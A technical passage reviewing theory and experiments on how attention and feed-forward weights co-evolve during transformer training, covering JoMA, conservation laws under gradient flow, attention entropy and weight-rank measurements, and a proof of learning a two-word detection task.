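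The softmax adds a correction because raising one logit lowers the other scores. With s and v_k as vectors over the tokens and ∘ for multiplication entry by entry, the logit equation becomes

dz/dt = Σ_k v_k ∘ dv_k/dt − Σ_k E[δ_k (s · v_k) s]

To integrate the second term, Tian and colleagues make two more assumptions. The first is that the attention vector s is uncorrelated with δ_k s across the batch, so that the average splits into a product and the term becomes s̄ Σ_k v_k · dv_k/dt, where s̄ = E[s] is the mean attention vector. The other is that s̄ does not change over time. The result is

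z(t) = ½ Σ_k v_k(t)² − ½ Σ_k ‖v_k(t)‖² s̄ + c

where v_k² means squaring each entry. With three tokens, uniform mean attention and a single neuron with weights (0.6, 0, 0), the logits are (0.12, −0.06, −0.06). They have the same 2 : −1 : −1 proportions as the logit gradients in the minimal model.

Both assumptions are hard to reconcile with learning. The no-correlation assumption holds if all sequences in the batch produce the same attention vector, but a classifier learns from differences between sequences, and δ_k depends on the class. The theorem states this assumption for the sum over neurons, but the proof requires it for each neuron separately. The second assumption is that the mean s̄ is constant, but s̄ averages the attention weights, which change whenever the logits change relative to one another. The formula should therefore be most accurate before the attention weights have changed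 much.

Tian and colleagues tested the softmax formula on a model with a linear MLP. They generated data in which the token frequencies either changed smoothly from one class to the next or were random for each class. In both cases, the formula's logits correlated highly with the trained logits. Neither half of the formula produced a high correlation alone, which suggests that the correction for normalization is necessary. Even with a high correlation, the formula can get the scale of the logits wrong, and scale determines how concentrated attention becomes.

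### Solving the equations for a linear MLP

Once the MLP weights determine attention, the equations for the MLP can be closed. Take exponential attention, one neuron, zero initialization and φ(x) = x. Substituting z_l = ½v_l² into step 2 gives

dv_l/dt = D_l exp(v_l²/2)

with D_l = E[δ n_l]/A. This is where *JoMA* uses stationary gradients, which make D_l a constant when φ is linear. D_l is proportional to the token's frequency times the average gradient signal in sequences that contain it. A common token whose signals cancel across classes has D_l near zero, and a frequent distinct token has a large D_l. The formula also covers every case in between, which the analysis in *Scan and Snap* does not.

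Each token now has its own equation, and separating the variables gives

∫₀^v_l exp(−r²/2) dr = D_l t

The integral is √(π/2) erf(v_l/√2), where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from 0 to infinity. So

erf(v_l/√2) = √(2/π) D_l t

and the ratio erf(v_l/√2)/D_l is the same for all tokens. The latest version that Tian and colleagues posted, from March 2024, prints erf(v_l/2) in this theorem. That is a slip in the constant, since the derivative of erf(v/2) is proportional to exp(−v²/4). The proof of another theorem in the same paper has the correct √2, and the conclusion about which token wins does not depend on it.

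For two tokens with D = (1, 0.5), the solution is:

| Time t | v₁ | v₂ | Growth of the attention ratio, exp(z₁ − z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 1.25 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 73 |

The first weight becomes infinite when √(2/π) t reaches 1, at t = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. At that time erf(v₂/√2) is one half, so the second weight stops near 0.67. A twofold difference in D therefore produces an unlimited difference in attention. Tian and colleagues call the resulting weights one-hot, because the weight of the token with the largest |D_l| grows without limit while all the others stay finite. They saw the same pattern in a simulation with softmax attention and cross-entropy, where a few components of the weight vector grew while the rest levelled off. The theorem carries over to softmax only if the denominator is equal across sequences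 and mean attention is uniform. In that case the correction shifts all logits by the same amount and has no effect. However, a winner-take-all process soon makes attention far from uniform.

In actual training, the weight cannot become infinite at a finite time if the loss is smooth and has a lower bound. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that gradient flow on such a loss has a solution for all time. A linear MLP with exponential attention and cross-entropy meets the paper's conditions, so an assumption used to derive the divergence must fail before t = 1.25. The only candidate is the assumption that the gradient is constant. Training with constant gradients in effect maximizes a fixed linear function of the neuron's output, which has no maximum. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the correct answer becomes more probable.

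A short calculation that is not in *JoMA* shows how much this matters. Take a single token with n_l/A = 1 and a logistic loss, so that δ = 1/(1 + e^h) with h = v exp(v²/2). When h is large, the equations reduce to dh/dt ≈ h² e^(−h). The output h then grows roughly like ln t, and the attention logit like ln ln t. The logit rises only from about 1.8 at t = 1,000 to about 2.2 at t = 1,000,000. Growth is slow in *Scan and Snap* for the same reason. The two theories therefore agree on which token ends up with the most attention for a linear MLP, but the finite-time solution describes only the early part of training.

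### Conservation laws in ordinary attention and MLP layers

The quantity z_l − ½ Σ_k v_kl² is constant for single-query data. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) defines a conservation law more strictly, as a function of a network's weights that gradient flow keeps constant for every dataset and every starting point. The version of the relation summed over queries meets this definition, but the single-query version does not.

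Along gradient flow, a function H of the weights changes at rate −∇H · ∇L. For H to stay constant on every dataset, ∇H must be perpendicular to every gradient that some dataset can produce. It must also be perpendicular to the directions that training can reach by switching back and forth between datasets, which can be computed with the Lie bracket. If the gradients and these additional directions together span k dimensions in a neighbourhood of weights, a network with P weights has exactly P − k independent conservation laws there. This count can be used to prove that a list of laws is complete.

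For attention, one family of laws follows from a few lines of algebra. Write the queries and keys of one head with matrices Q and K, so that the logits depend only on the product QᵀK, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that product. Gradient flow is

dQ/dt = −K Gᵀ, dK/dt = −Q G

and therefore

d(QQᵀ)/dt = −(K Gᵀ Qᵀ + Q G Kᵀ) = d(KKᵀ)/dt

The difference QQᵀ − KKᵀ is constant. The value matrix V and the output matrix O enter only through VᵀO, so VVᵀ − OOᵀ is constant for the same reason. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, for a single head, every other conservation law is a function of these near any weights for which the combined matrices (Q, K) and (V, O) have full rank. The proof also requires a loss whose gradients can point in any output direction, which holds for squared error. For a head of width 64 in a model of width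 768, each matrix difference has 2,080 independent entries, which gives 4,160 laws on 196,608 weights and leaves most of the motion unconstrained.

With several heads, the same differences stay constant for each head. Marcotte and colleagues left open whether other quantities are also conserved. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gave a proof that there are none, but Nguyen and Montúfar found a missing step in it and published their own proof. Theirs assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. It also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values.

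Rotary positional encoding, which many current language models use, removes most of the query-key laws. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran and colleagues find that, for each pair, only the difference between the squared sizes of the corresponding parts of Q and K remains constant, so a head of width 64 keeps 32 laws instead of 2,080.

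For the MLP, the laws depend on the nonlinearity:

| MLP | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Linear, two layers | All entries of W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ |
| ReLU | For each neuron, squared length of its output weights minus squared length of its input weights |
| GELU or SiLU | Nothing |
| SwiGLU | For each neuron, squared length of its output weights minus squared length of the weights in its linear branch |

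The ReLU law exists because doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU, lack this scaling property, and Tran and colleagues prove that networks built with them have no laws except constants. SwiGLU, the usual choice in recent language models, multiplies a SiLU branch by a linear branch, so doubling the linear branch's weights and halving the output weights leaves the function unchanged. A residual connection around a layer doesn't change any of this because it adds a term that doesn't depend on the layer's weights.

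### Laws that would link attention to the MLP

All these laws compare matrices within one layer, whereas *JoMA* relates attention logits to the weights of the MLP above them. Existing results only partly address whether any law of that kind holds in an ordinary transformer block.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that in a deep transformer with single-head attention, ReLU MLPs and no normalization, any law that depends on the weights of only one residual block is a law of that block in isolation. The attention layer and the MLP count as separate blocks here, so the theorem doesn't cover laws that combine them. To look for combined laws, they computed numerically how many directions the gradients span in a residual network with two blocks. They found no additional laws, except when the network had width one. But they ran this search only on ReLU residual networks without attention, so it doesn't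 establish whether logits and MLP weights are related in a transformer.

Nguyen and Montúfar prove more generally that all conservation laws of a network come from its components if the network's overall function determines the function of each component. They apply their framework to grouped-query attention, polynomial networks and deep linear networks, and they note that the condition fails when two trained matrices simply multiply each other. In that case, laws across layers exist. If a block had no residual connection and no normalization between attention and the MLP, then O and W_1 would affect the loss only through the product W_1Oᵀ, and W_1ᵀW_1 − OᵀO would be constant. A residual connection breaks this law because W_1 then also acts directly on the block's input.

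The identity in *JoMA* is consistent with the short list of laws for ordinary attention because the two concern different models. *JoMA* has free logits, fixed values and a normalization that does not depend on the logits. In an ordinary block, the logits come from Q and K, the values change during training, and a softmax couples the logits. The completeness theorems therefore do not support using the identity as an exact law for ordinary blocks.

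### Finite steps, weight decay and Adam

Actual training takes discrete steps on random batches. Let H be a conservation law, and let step i have size τ_i. Since ∇H is at right angles to the gradient of every batch, the first-order change in H is zero, and only the second-order term remains. Marcotte and colleagues turn this into a bound on the expected drift after k steps:

E|H(θ_k) − H(θ_0)| ≤ ½ C_H C_L Σ_i τ_i²

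Here C_H bounds the second derivative of H and C_L bounds the mean squared gradient. At a constant step size τ, the overall bound grows like τ²k, so halving the step size while keeping the total training time τk fixed halves the bound. The gradient bound C_L is an assumption that deep networks may not satisfy.

For the exponential identity, a step of size η changes z_l by η Σ_k v_kl r_kl, where r_kl = E[δ_k s_l]. The same step changes half the sum of squares, ½ Σ_k v_kl², by that amount plus ½η² Σ_k r_kl². The logits therefore drift a little further below the formula's value at every step.

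Marcotte and colleagues trained a transformer on film reviews with plain SGD and tracked QQᵀ − KKᵀ in one head of the first layer. Its drift scaled with the square of the step size, as predicted, but each run lasted only 50 steps. Tran and colleagues found the same scaling in vision transformers and in language models with the Qwen-3 architecture. In longer runs of a language model at constant step size, Nguyen and Montúfar found that the laws could hold approximately while the loss fell, but deteriorated for some groups of weights.

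Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at a rate λ, makes the quantities conserved by the quadratic laws decay at rate 2λ. The difference QQᵀ − KKᵀ therefore goes to zero, and the query and key matrices become balanced. The exponential identity has no such simple counterpart, because weight decay shrinks the logit at rate λ but the squared MLP weights at rate 2λ.

Adam has a much larger effect. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version, without averaging over past gradients, in which every weight moves at the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters:

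dθ/dt = −sign(∇L)

The numerical experiments found no conservation laws for two-layer linear networks or for an attention layer, because the sign vectors spanned every direction in weight space. The one exception was a linear network with a single input, neuron and output, where |U| − |V| is constant. These results describe a limiting case of Adam, since the full algorithm averages past gradients.

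A similar calculation for *JoMA* shows why the number of neurons matters. With exponential attention, one query and one neuron, the sign flow gives dz_l/dt = sign(v_l) dv_l/dt whenever the gradient is not zero. This gives z_l = |v_l| + c_l, so the logit follows the absolute value of the weight instead of half its square. With two or more neurons, the logit's direction depends on the sign of Σ_k v_kl r_kl. The MLP weight updates depend only on the signs of the individual r_kl, which do not determine the sign of the sum. For example, if two neurons have weights 2 and 1 and their r_kl have opposite signs, the logit can rise or fall depending on which product v_kl r_kl is larger in magnitude, but the weights move the same way in either case.

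## How a nonlinear feed-forward layer changes attention: first narrower, then wider

In the equations in *JoMA*, attention concentrates on a single token when the MLP is linear. When the MLP is nonlinear, the derivative φ′ enters the gradient, and Tian and colleagues predict that attention first narrows to the tokens that occur most often with the query, then widens again to include rarer ones.

The prediction that attention narrows and then widens comes from a short equation for one neuron. Tian and colleagues derive it using one theorem and several simplifications, and the later widening depends heavily on the simplifications.

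### From clusters to a single equation

Let x be the vector of token frequencies in a sequence and v the neuron's weights for those tokens. Tian and colleagues assume that the sequences fall into clusters. Within cluster c, x varies equally in all directions around a centre x̄_c (the distribution is isotropic), and the gradient arriving at the neuron from above is constant. They also assume uniform attention, so that the MLP sees x itself. Their Theorem 3 averages the neuron's gradient over the clusters. When v has length one, the result is

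dv/dt = Σ_c a_c [θ₁(r_c) x̄_c + θ₂(r_c) v]

Here a_c is the cluster's probability times its gradient, and r_c is the neuron's input at the cluster centre. The factor θ₁ is the average of φ′ over the cluster. For ReLU, this average is the fraction of the cluster's sequences that activate the neuron, so a cluster that rarely activates it has little effect on the neuron's weights.

The theorem also gives a formula for v of other lengths, which divides the first term by ‖v‖ and the second by ‖v‖³. That formula fails for a linear φ, where φ′ = 1 and the first term should be x̄_c for any length of v. The formula is correct when ‖v‖ = 1, which is the only case the later steps use.

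Four simplifications follow:

1. Hold v at unit length, so that only motion at right angles to v remains. The θ₂ term drops out, and each cluster contributes a multiple of μ_c − (v · μ_c)v, where μ_c is x̄_c rescaled to length one.
2. Suppose that v is close to one cluster centre and far from the rest. Then θ₁ is much larger for that cluster, and the others can be ignored. Write μ for its μ_c.
3. Since v is close to μ, replace v · μ by 1. The error is half the squared distance between them.
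4. Put attention back in. By the relation between logits and MLP weights for exponential attention, each token's gradient gains a factor exp(v_l²/2).

The result, with a constant factor left out, is

dv_l/dt ∝ (μ_l − v_l) exp(v_l²/2)

Each weight v_l now has a finite target, μ_l, which is larger for tokens more frequent in the cluster. Attention speeds up the approach to large targets more than to small ones.

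The finite target comes from step 1. If φ is linear, then θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and holding v at unit length gives the same equation, except that μ points along the sum of all the a_c x̄_c. The result therefore differs from the winner-take-all result largely because the length of v is fixed rather than free. The nonlinearity lets a neuron specialize in one cluster. For a nonlinear neuron of free length, *JoMA* has only an appendix, headed "tentative", on where the weights could come to rest, and it does not establish that training leads there.

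Step 4 is the other weak point because it adds non-uniform attention to a formula derived for uniform attention. The order of the steps also matters. For two tokens with μ = (0.83, 0.55), the ratio of the components is 1.5. If the attention factor is applied before the unit-length condition and the θ₂ term is ignored, the weights settle at a ratio of about 2.0 instead of at μ.

### How much faster the large components converge

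Theorem 4 is a rigorous statement about the reduced equation. Let R_j(t) = 1 − v_j(t)/μ_j be the relative error of component j. For any two components,

ln[R_j(0)/R_j(t)] / ln[R_k(0)/R_k(t)] = exp((μ_j² − μ_k²)/2) × (1 + Λ_jk(t))

The correction Λ_jk is at most C exp(μ_k²/2) / ln[R_k(0)/R_k(t)] in absolute value, where C depends only on the initial errors. The correction goes to zero as component k converges.

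For components of 0.9 and 0.3, the exponential factor is exp(0.36) ≈ 1.43. If we ignore the correction and both start with the same relative error, the large component has 0.1^1.43, or about 4%, of its error left when the small one has 10%. Unit length keeps every component at or below 1, so the factor cannot exceed √e ≈ 1.65.

The correction is not small at this stage. If both weights start at zero, the constants in the proof give C ≈ 7, and the bound on Λ is about 3.2 when the small component has 10% error, which is too loose to show which component has converged further. Integrating the equation directly gives the large component an error of about 6% instead of 4%, so it does converge faster, but by less than the headline ratio suggests. The proof's bound falls below 0.1 only when the small component's error is down to about 10⁻³² of its initial value.

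### From convergence speeds to attention entropy

Tian and colleagues simulated the reduced equation and plotted the entropy of softmax(v²). The entropy fell while the large components grew, then rose when the small ones caught up.

The size of this effect depends on the size of the logits. One neuron at unit length gives logits of at most ½, so no token can receive more than 1.65 times another's initial advantage. For components of 0.9 and 0.3 that start at zero, the difference between the two logits peaks only about 0.00002 above its final value of 0.36, so attention barely narrows and the rebound is negligible. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a study of attention that specializes too early, includes a bound that is useful for comparison. For one of N tokens to receive a share 1 − ε of the attention, the logits must span at least ln[(N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε], which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and a share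 of one half.

Many neurons together can reach such values, because their squared weights add up in the logit. Suppose 13 identical neurons all have the target (0.83, 0.55). Multiplying their common weight vector by √13 turns the system back into the one-neuron equation, now with targets of 3 and 2. Starting from zero, it has this solution, with attention computed as the softmax of the logits:

| Time | First weight, % of target | Second weight, % of target | Attention on first token | Entropy |
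|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.34 | 33 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.56 | 67 | 49 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 0.68 | almost 100 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.88 | 100 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 100 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

The first token's weight is close to its target while the second token's weight still has 41% of the way to go. From then on, only the second logit rises, and attention widens. It does not become uniform again because the targets differ.

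The weights in this example start at zero, as they must for attention to be uniform before any learning. But the equation was derived for v close to μ and at unit length. If v stays at unit length, the rebound can disappear. With two tokens, positive weights and a fixed bias, v can only move along a circular arc towards its resting point, so attention that starts uniform narrows and never widens. The prediction is therefore an extrapolation, though its intuition could still hold in a real network, where weights can approach finite values for other reasons, such as a loss with a finite minimum or weight decay.

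### The prediction for the rank of the MLP's lower matrix

Attention entropy depends on the input text, whereas the rank of a weight matrix does not. Tian and colleagues therefore also predict that the rank of the MLP's lower matrix W_1 drops while the components with large targets dominate, then recovers when the others catch up. They measure the stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂², which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole matrix and rises as more directions contribute.

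No theorem in *JoMA* covers this step. The reduced equation describes one neuron, but rank depends on how neurons differ. In the example with 13 identical neurons, the rank of W_1 is 1 throughout, even while attention widens. The rank can recover only if different neurons learn different rare tokens. The initial drop is weak evidence for the theory, and less distinctive than the recovery, because a randomly initialized matrix has a high stable rank and any strong direction that training adds will lower it.

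### Several layers and a tree of hidden causes

The delay for rare tokens seems to bring no benefit in a single layer, but Tian and colleagues argue that it helps in a deep network when the data are hierarchical. They model the data as a tree of binary variables below a class label. Each variable copies its parent's value with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The variables at the bottom determine which tokens appear in the sequence.

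Two tokens that share a close ancestor tend to appear together. Theorem 5 makes this exact. If the nearest common ancestor of tokens l and m is H levels above them in a tree of depth L, then

P(l appears | m appears) = ½ (1 + ρ^(2H) − 2ρ^(L−1)ρ₀) / (1 − ρ^(L−1)ρ₀)

The parameter ρ₀ describes the top of the tree and is close to 1 when each variable below the class label is rarely active. If ρ and ρ₀ are both 1 − ε for a small ε, the formula reduces to roughly 1 − H/L. In a tree of depth 5, a token appears with m about 80% of the time if their common ancestor is one level up, and about 20% of the time if it is four levels up.

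This contrast requires rare tokens as well as reliable copying. With ρ = 0.99 but ρ₀ = 0, every token appears in half of all sequences, and the two probabilities become 99% and 96%, so frequency then provides little information about the tree.

When the contrast is strong, Theorem 4 suggests an order of learning. Attention in the lowest layer first connects m with its close relatives, and neurons come to represent their common ancestor. These ancestors act like tokens for the next layer and co-occur with their close relatives in turn. A distant pair such as m and l′ has little direct influence in the lowest layer, because the association between them forms slowly and the layers above can capture it first.

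The argument is qualitative. Theorem 5 concerns only the data, and Theorem 4 concerns one neuron in one layer, with a constant gradient from above. Neither shows that neurons will represent the hidden variables, or that a lower layer will finish before an upper layer learns the distant association directly. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that gradient descent can learn a related family of hierarchical data, but it trains the network layer by layer, which fixes in advance the order in which the layers learn. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on learning from such data, concludes that a complete dynamical theory of learning across layers "remains elusive".

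Transformers also appear to learn more slowly because they have to discover the groups. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), convolutional networks, whose connections followed the tree, reduced their loss much faster than transformers on trees of depth four.

### The tests from 2023

Tian and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on two WikiText collections with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In one-layer models, attention entropy fell and then rose, much as in the simulation. Deeper models showed a similar curve in their top layers but not in their bottom ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to interactions between layers. A large learning rate made attention extremely concentrated. Across learning rates, the runs in which entropy rebounded had the lowest validation loss, but this correlation does not show that the rebound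 itself improved the model.

They then examined saved checkpoints of OPT-2.7B and of three Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The fall and rise in attention entropy was weaker in these models. The stable rank of the lower MLP matrix followed the predicted course more clearly in the top layers, but in the bottom layers it only fell. The encoder-decoder check, which used BERT, gave similar curves. Explaining the bottom layers' deviation as suppression by the top layers makes the prediction harder to refute, because the theory does not predict where the suppression should begin.

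Tian and colleagues also tested whether neurons represent the hidden variables of the tree. They trained three-layer transformers on sequences from three-level trees and matched each hidden variable with the most strongly correlated neuron in the corresponding layer. With 20 or 30 classes, the average correlation was 0.94 to 1.00 at the lowest level and 0.66 to 0.81 one level up. In one setting with 50 classes, the average one level up was only 0.55. Choosing the best match among many neurons raises these correlations. They also describe the network after training, so they don't show whether the lower level was learned first.

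### Measurements of attention entropy since 2025

Later work confirms the narrowing more often than the widening. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows the eight heads of a one-layer transformer that learns a linear map. The entropy of two heads drops during the same short period in which the model learns one row of the map, and these heads attend to the inputs that the row requires. On one version of the task, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it converged in under 1,000 when the experimenters biased attention towards the correct pattern from the start.

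For language models, *S³* (2026), a study of merging reasoning models, reports that gradient descent brings attention entropy close to a stationary value. Entropy could have been lower earlier in training, so this result does not show whether attention widened.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) examines trained Pythia models and finds that attention entropy is lower in later layers on average, although some early heads are concentrated too. So the top layers, where the 2023 tests found the rebound, do not end up with especially wide attention. This result is also consistent with entropy having rebounded earlier in training from an even lower level.

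The choice of feed-forward layer affects how early attention narrows, as one would expect from a theory of coupled training. In *Learning Less Is More*, a model with a GPT-style MLP had an entropy of 0.621 in its upper attention layers early in training. Matched models with gated MLPs such as SwiGLU had smaller logits and higher entropy. The paper attributes this difference to gating slowing the growth of the logits while the layers below are still immature. This mechanism differs from the one in *JoMA*.

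### Measurements of weight rank since 2025

The clearest drop and recovery in rank appears in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026). Hang, Yao and colleagues trained models of up to about 3.2 billion parameters, using either small or standard random initial weights. With small initial weights, the stable rank of the attention and MLP matrices dropped steeply and then climbed, whereas with standard ones it started high and declined slowly. The small weights are closer to *JoMA*'s assumption that weights start at or near zero, and the result suggests that *JoMA*'s prediction does not carry over to ordinary initialization.

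Even the match with small initialization has another possible explanation. Hang and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to condensation, in which the rows of a matrix first align along a few directions and later diversify. Condensation also occurs in plain MLPs, which have no attention, so a rank recovery alone cannot confirm the coupling in *JoMA*. Training the same MLP with attention frozen at uniform would help separate the two explanations. Rising rank in the weights also did not bring more evenly spread attention, since the 1.5-billion-parameter models with small initialization put about 0.11 more of their attention on the first token than those with standard initialization.

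Several other studies find that the spectrum settles early. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, tracked the singular values of each matrix, divided by their sum, in GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to two billion parameters. These relative values soon came close to their final pattern, while the matrices themselves kept changing. In the smallest model, most of the adjustment happened in the first 1,000 steps. Stable rank depends only on the relative singular values, so a large recovery would have to happen early, though a slow drift afterwards is still possible.

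In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) found that the stable rank of the query and key matrices settled in the first quarter of training, in models of up to 87 million parameters. The rank of the MLP's upper matrix, which writes the result back into the network, kept rising until the learning rate began to decay. This fits the idea that a model learns where to attend before it finishes learning what to store. But *JoMA*'s prediction is about the lower matrix, and the early settling of the query and key ranks gives no sign that attention reorganizes later.

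The rank of the weight matrices also depends on the data and the optimizer. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of the attention matrices fell sharply and then levelled off during training on language. When the models trained on formal logical derivations first, the rank of both attention and MLP matrices fell throughout that stage. By contrast, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the effective rank, a related measure, of the lower MLP matrix in a 160-million-parameter model rose during training with Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the singular values of each update. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds that stronger weight decay lowers the stable rank, even in networks that still make many errors.

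*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) also finds a drop and recovery, but it measures the vectors that a model computes rather than its weights. In Pythia-1.4B, the effective dimension of these vectors shows a sharp early drop, a recovery and a late decline. *JoMA* does not predict the late decline. The vectors also depend on all the layers and the input text, so their dimension can recover without any change in the rank of one MLP matrix.

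## Following all the weight matrices at once from random initialization

*JoMA* treats the attention logits as free parameters and keeps the value vectors fixed. Yang and colleagues instead train separate query, key and value matrices together with the lower layer of a linear MLP, all from random Gaussian weights, and prove that the loss comes close to zero. But their proof is for a task so simple that attention contributes almost nothing to the solution.

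### Detecting two words

To answer "Is Bob eating a banana?" from a paragraph, a model has to detect whether "Bob" and "banana" both occur. The artificial version of this task uses sequences of L words. Word 3 is a common word like "the" and occurs once in every sequence. Half the sequences also contain both words 1 and 2, and their label y is +1. The other half have label −1 and are split equally among sequences with word 1 but not word 2, word 2 but not word 1, and neither. Irrelevant words fill the remaining positions.

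The MLP has m₁ neurons with trained weights w_k and fixed random signs c_k = ±1 at the top. A word with value vector v_i therefore has a single score, the counterpart of the output weight in the minimal model:

b_i = Σ_k c_k w_k · v_i

Each position has its own query, and the model sums the L results. Under uniform attention, each result is the average of the scores in the sequence, so their sum is the total of those scores.

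Suppose words 1, 2 and 3 have scores 1, 1 and −1.5, and irrelevant words have score zero. Under uniform attention, the prediction is 0.5 when both target words appear, −0.5 when only one does and −1.5 when neither does, so all four types of sequence get the correct sign. The common word's negative score makes the prediction positive only when both target words appear.

### A closed system of inner products

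Yang and colleagues follow inner products between the transformed vectors, because the prediction depends on the matrices only through these products. The logit a = qk from the earlier example changes at rate (q² + k²)r, where r = −dL/da, so a alone does not determine its rate of change. But q² and k² both change at rate 2ar, so a, q² and k² form a closed system, meaning that their values together determine all three rates.

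In the full model, the product of a neuron with a value vector changes at a rate that depends on neuron–neuron and value–value products. Similarly, key–query products change at a rate that depends on key–key and query–query products. These six kinds of product form a closed system that determines the softmax weights at any time.

The fixed signs allow a shorter version. All neurons receive the same update apart from the sign, so only the vector w = Σ_k c_k w_k matters for the prediction. For a sequence with prediction f, let r = 1/(1 + e^(yf)) be its error under the logistic loss. Let D_i be the average over the training set of y r times the total attention that word i receives. Summing the equations of Yang and colleagues over the neurons gives

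db_i/dt = ‖w‖² D_i + m₁ Σ_j D_j (v_i · v_j)

d‖w‖²/dt = 2m₁ Σ_j D_j b_j

d(v_i · v_j)/dt = D_i b_j + D_j b_i

Because of the factor m₁, w trains like a single output vector with a learning rate m₁ times that of the other matrices. In this model, adding neurons makes the MLP train faster but doesn't make it more expressive.

In the experiment that accompanies the theory, the closed system is slightly larger than the original one, with 59,616 distinct products of the six kinds compared with 57,344 trained weights. Its advantages are that each product has a direct meaning and that products of different random vectors start near zero when the vectors have many dimensions.

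### Phase 1: the scores separate the classes

At the start every prediction is close to zero and every error is about ½. Word 1 occurs in half the sequences with a positive label and in one sixth with a negative one, so D_1 = ½(½ − 1/6) = 1/6. The common word occurs equally often with both labels, so D_3 = 0.

The scores of the two target words therefore rise first. As they rise, the error shrinks on sequences with both words and grows on sequences with only one. This makes D_3 negative, and the common word's score starts to fall.

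The table shows a numerical solution for uniform attention. It leaves out irrelevant words and the second term in db_i/dt, which is small at first. The units of time absorb the factor ‖w‖².

| Time | Score of each target word | Score of common word | Prediction, both words | Prediction, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
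| 13 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 1.32 | −1.49 | 1.16 | −0.17 |

The model's predictions for sequences with one target word first move towards the wrong answer and become correct only after time 13. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the loss on these sequences likewise rises during training before it falls.

Each irrelevant word occurs in only one of the n training sequences, so its score changes about 1/n as fast as a target word's. The theorem requires n to be at least of order L², which keeps the combined effect of the irrelevant words in a sequence small.

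By the Phase 1 theorem, with high probability, the target words have positive scores of constant size and the common word has a negative score of constant size within a time of order 1/m, where m is the length of the query, key and value vectors. By then the model's prediction has the correct sign for every training sequence. The loss is still of constant size because the predictions are small, and the key–query products are still close to their random initial values.

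This separation of speeds results from the initialization that Yang and colleagues require, and is not a separate assumption. The query, key and value weights start with a standard deviation of about 1/√(Lm), and the MLP weights with about 1/√m₁. Initially, ‖w‖² is therefore of order m, so the scores change at a rate of order m. When Phase 2 begins, the key–query products change at a rate of only about 1/(L²√m). All these orders omit logarithmic factors.

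### Phase 2: errors that stay in balance

In Phase 2 all the matrices change. The logit from the query of word 1 to word 2 rises, while its logit to the common word falls. The same happens with words 1 and 2 swapped. The value vectors of these two target words become more aligned with each other and less aligned with that of the common word. The scores grow, and the predictions move away from zero in the correct direction.

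Lower attention to the common word raises the prediction whether a sequence contains both target words or only one. This helps when both are present but hurts when only one is, because the correct answer is then negative. The logit still falls because the sequences with both words have the larger total error.

To prove that the loss keeps falling, Yang and colleagues have to rule out that one type of sequence improves while another stalls. The common word's score must fall faster than either target word's score rises, or sequences with one target word would drift towards the wrong answer. It must also fall more slowly than the two rise together, or sequences with both would. For some constant C > 0, they prove

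(1 + C) max(db_1/dt, db_2/dt) ≤ −db_3/dt ≤ (1 − C)(db_1/dt + db_2/dt)

This results from a property called "automatic balancing of gradients". Let R_12 be the total error on sequences with both target words, R_1 and R_2 the totals for those with only word 1 or only word 2, and R_0 the total for those with neither. Under nearly uniform attention, b_1 rises in proportion to R_12 − R_1, b_2 rises in proportion to R_12 − R_2, and b_3 falls in proportion to R_1 + R_2 + R_0 − R_12. If R_1 becomes larger than R_2, b_1 rises more slowly than b_2. The predictions for sequences with only word 1 then fall faster, so R_1 shrinks relative to R_2, which corrects the imbalance. By a similar argument, the ratio of −db_3/dt to db_1/dt stays within a fixed range.

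In the simplified case where attention stays uniform and irrelevant words have no effect, a standard result about logistic regression gives the limit of this ratio. The scores converge in direction to the max-margin solution, the shortest vector (b_1, b_2, b_3) for which every prediction is at least 1 in the correct direction. Here it is (2, 2, −3), and the scores (1, 1, −1.5) in the earlier example point in the same direction. The error totals R_12, R_1 and R_2 approach the ratio 7 : 5 : 5, while R_0 becomes negligible. The common word's score then falls 1.5 times as fast as each target word's score rises, which is halfway between the two bounds required for the proof.

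The final theorem is that, after a time polynomial in m, both the training loss and the loss on new sequences from the same distribution are at most 1/poly(m).

### How little attention has to learn

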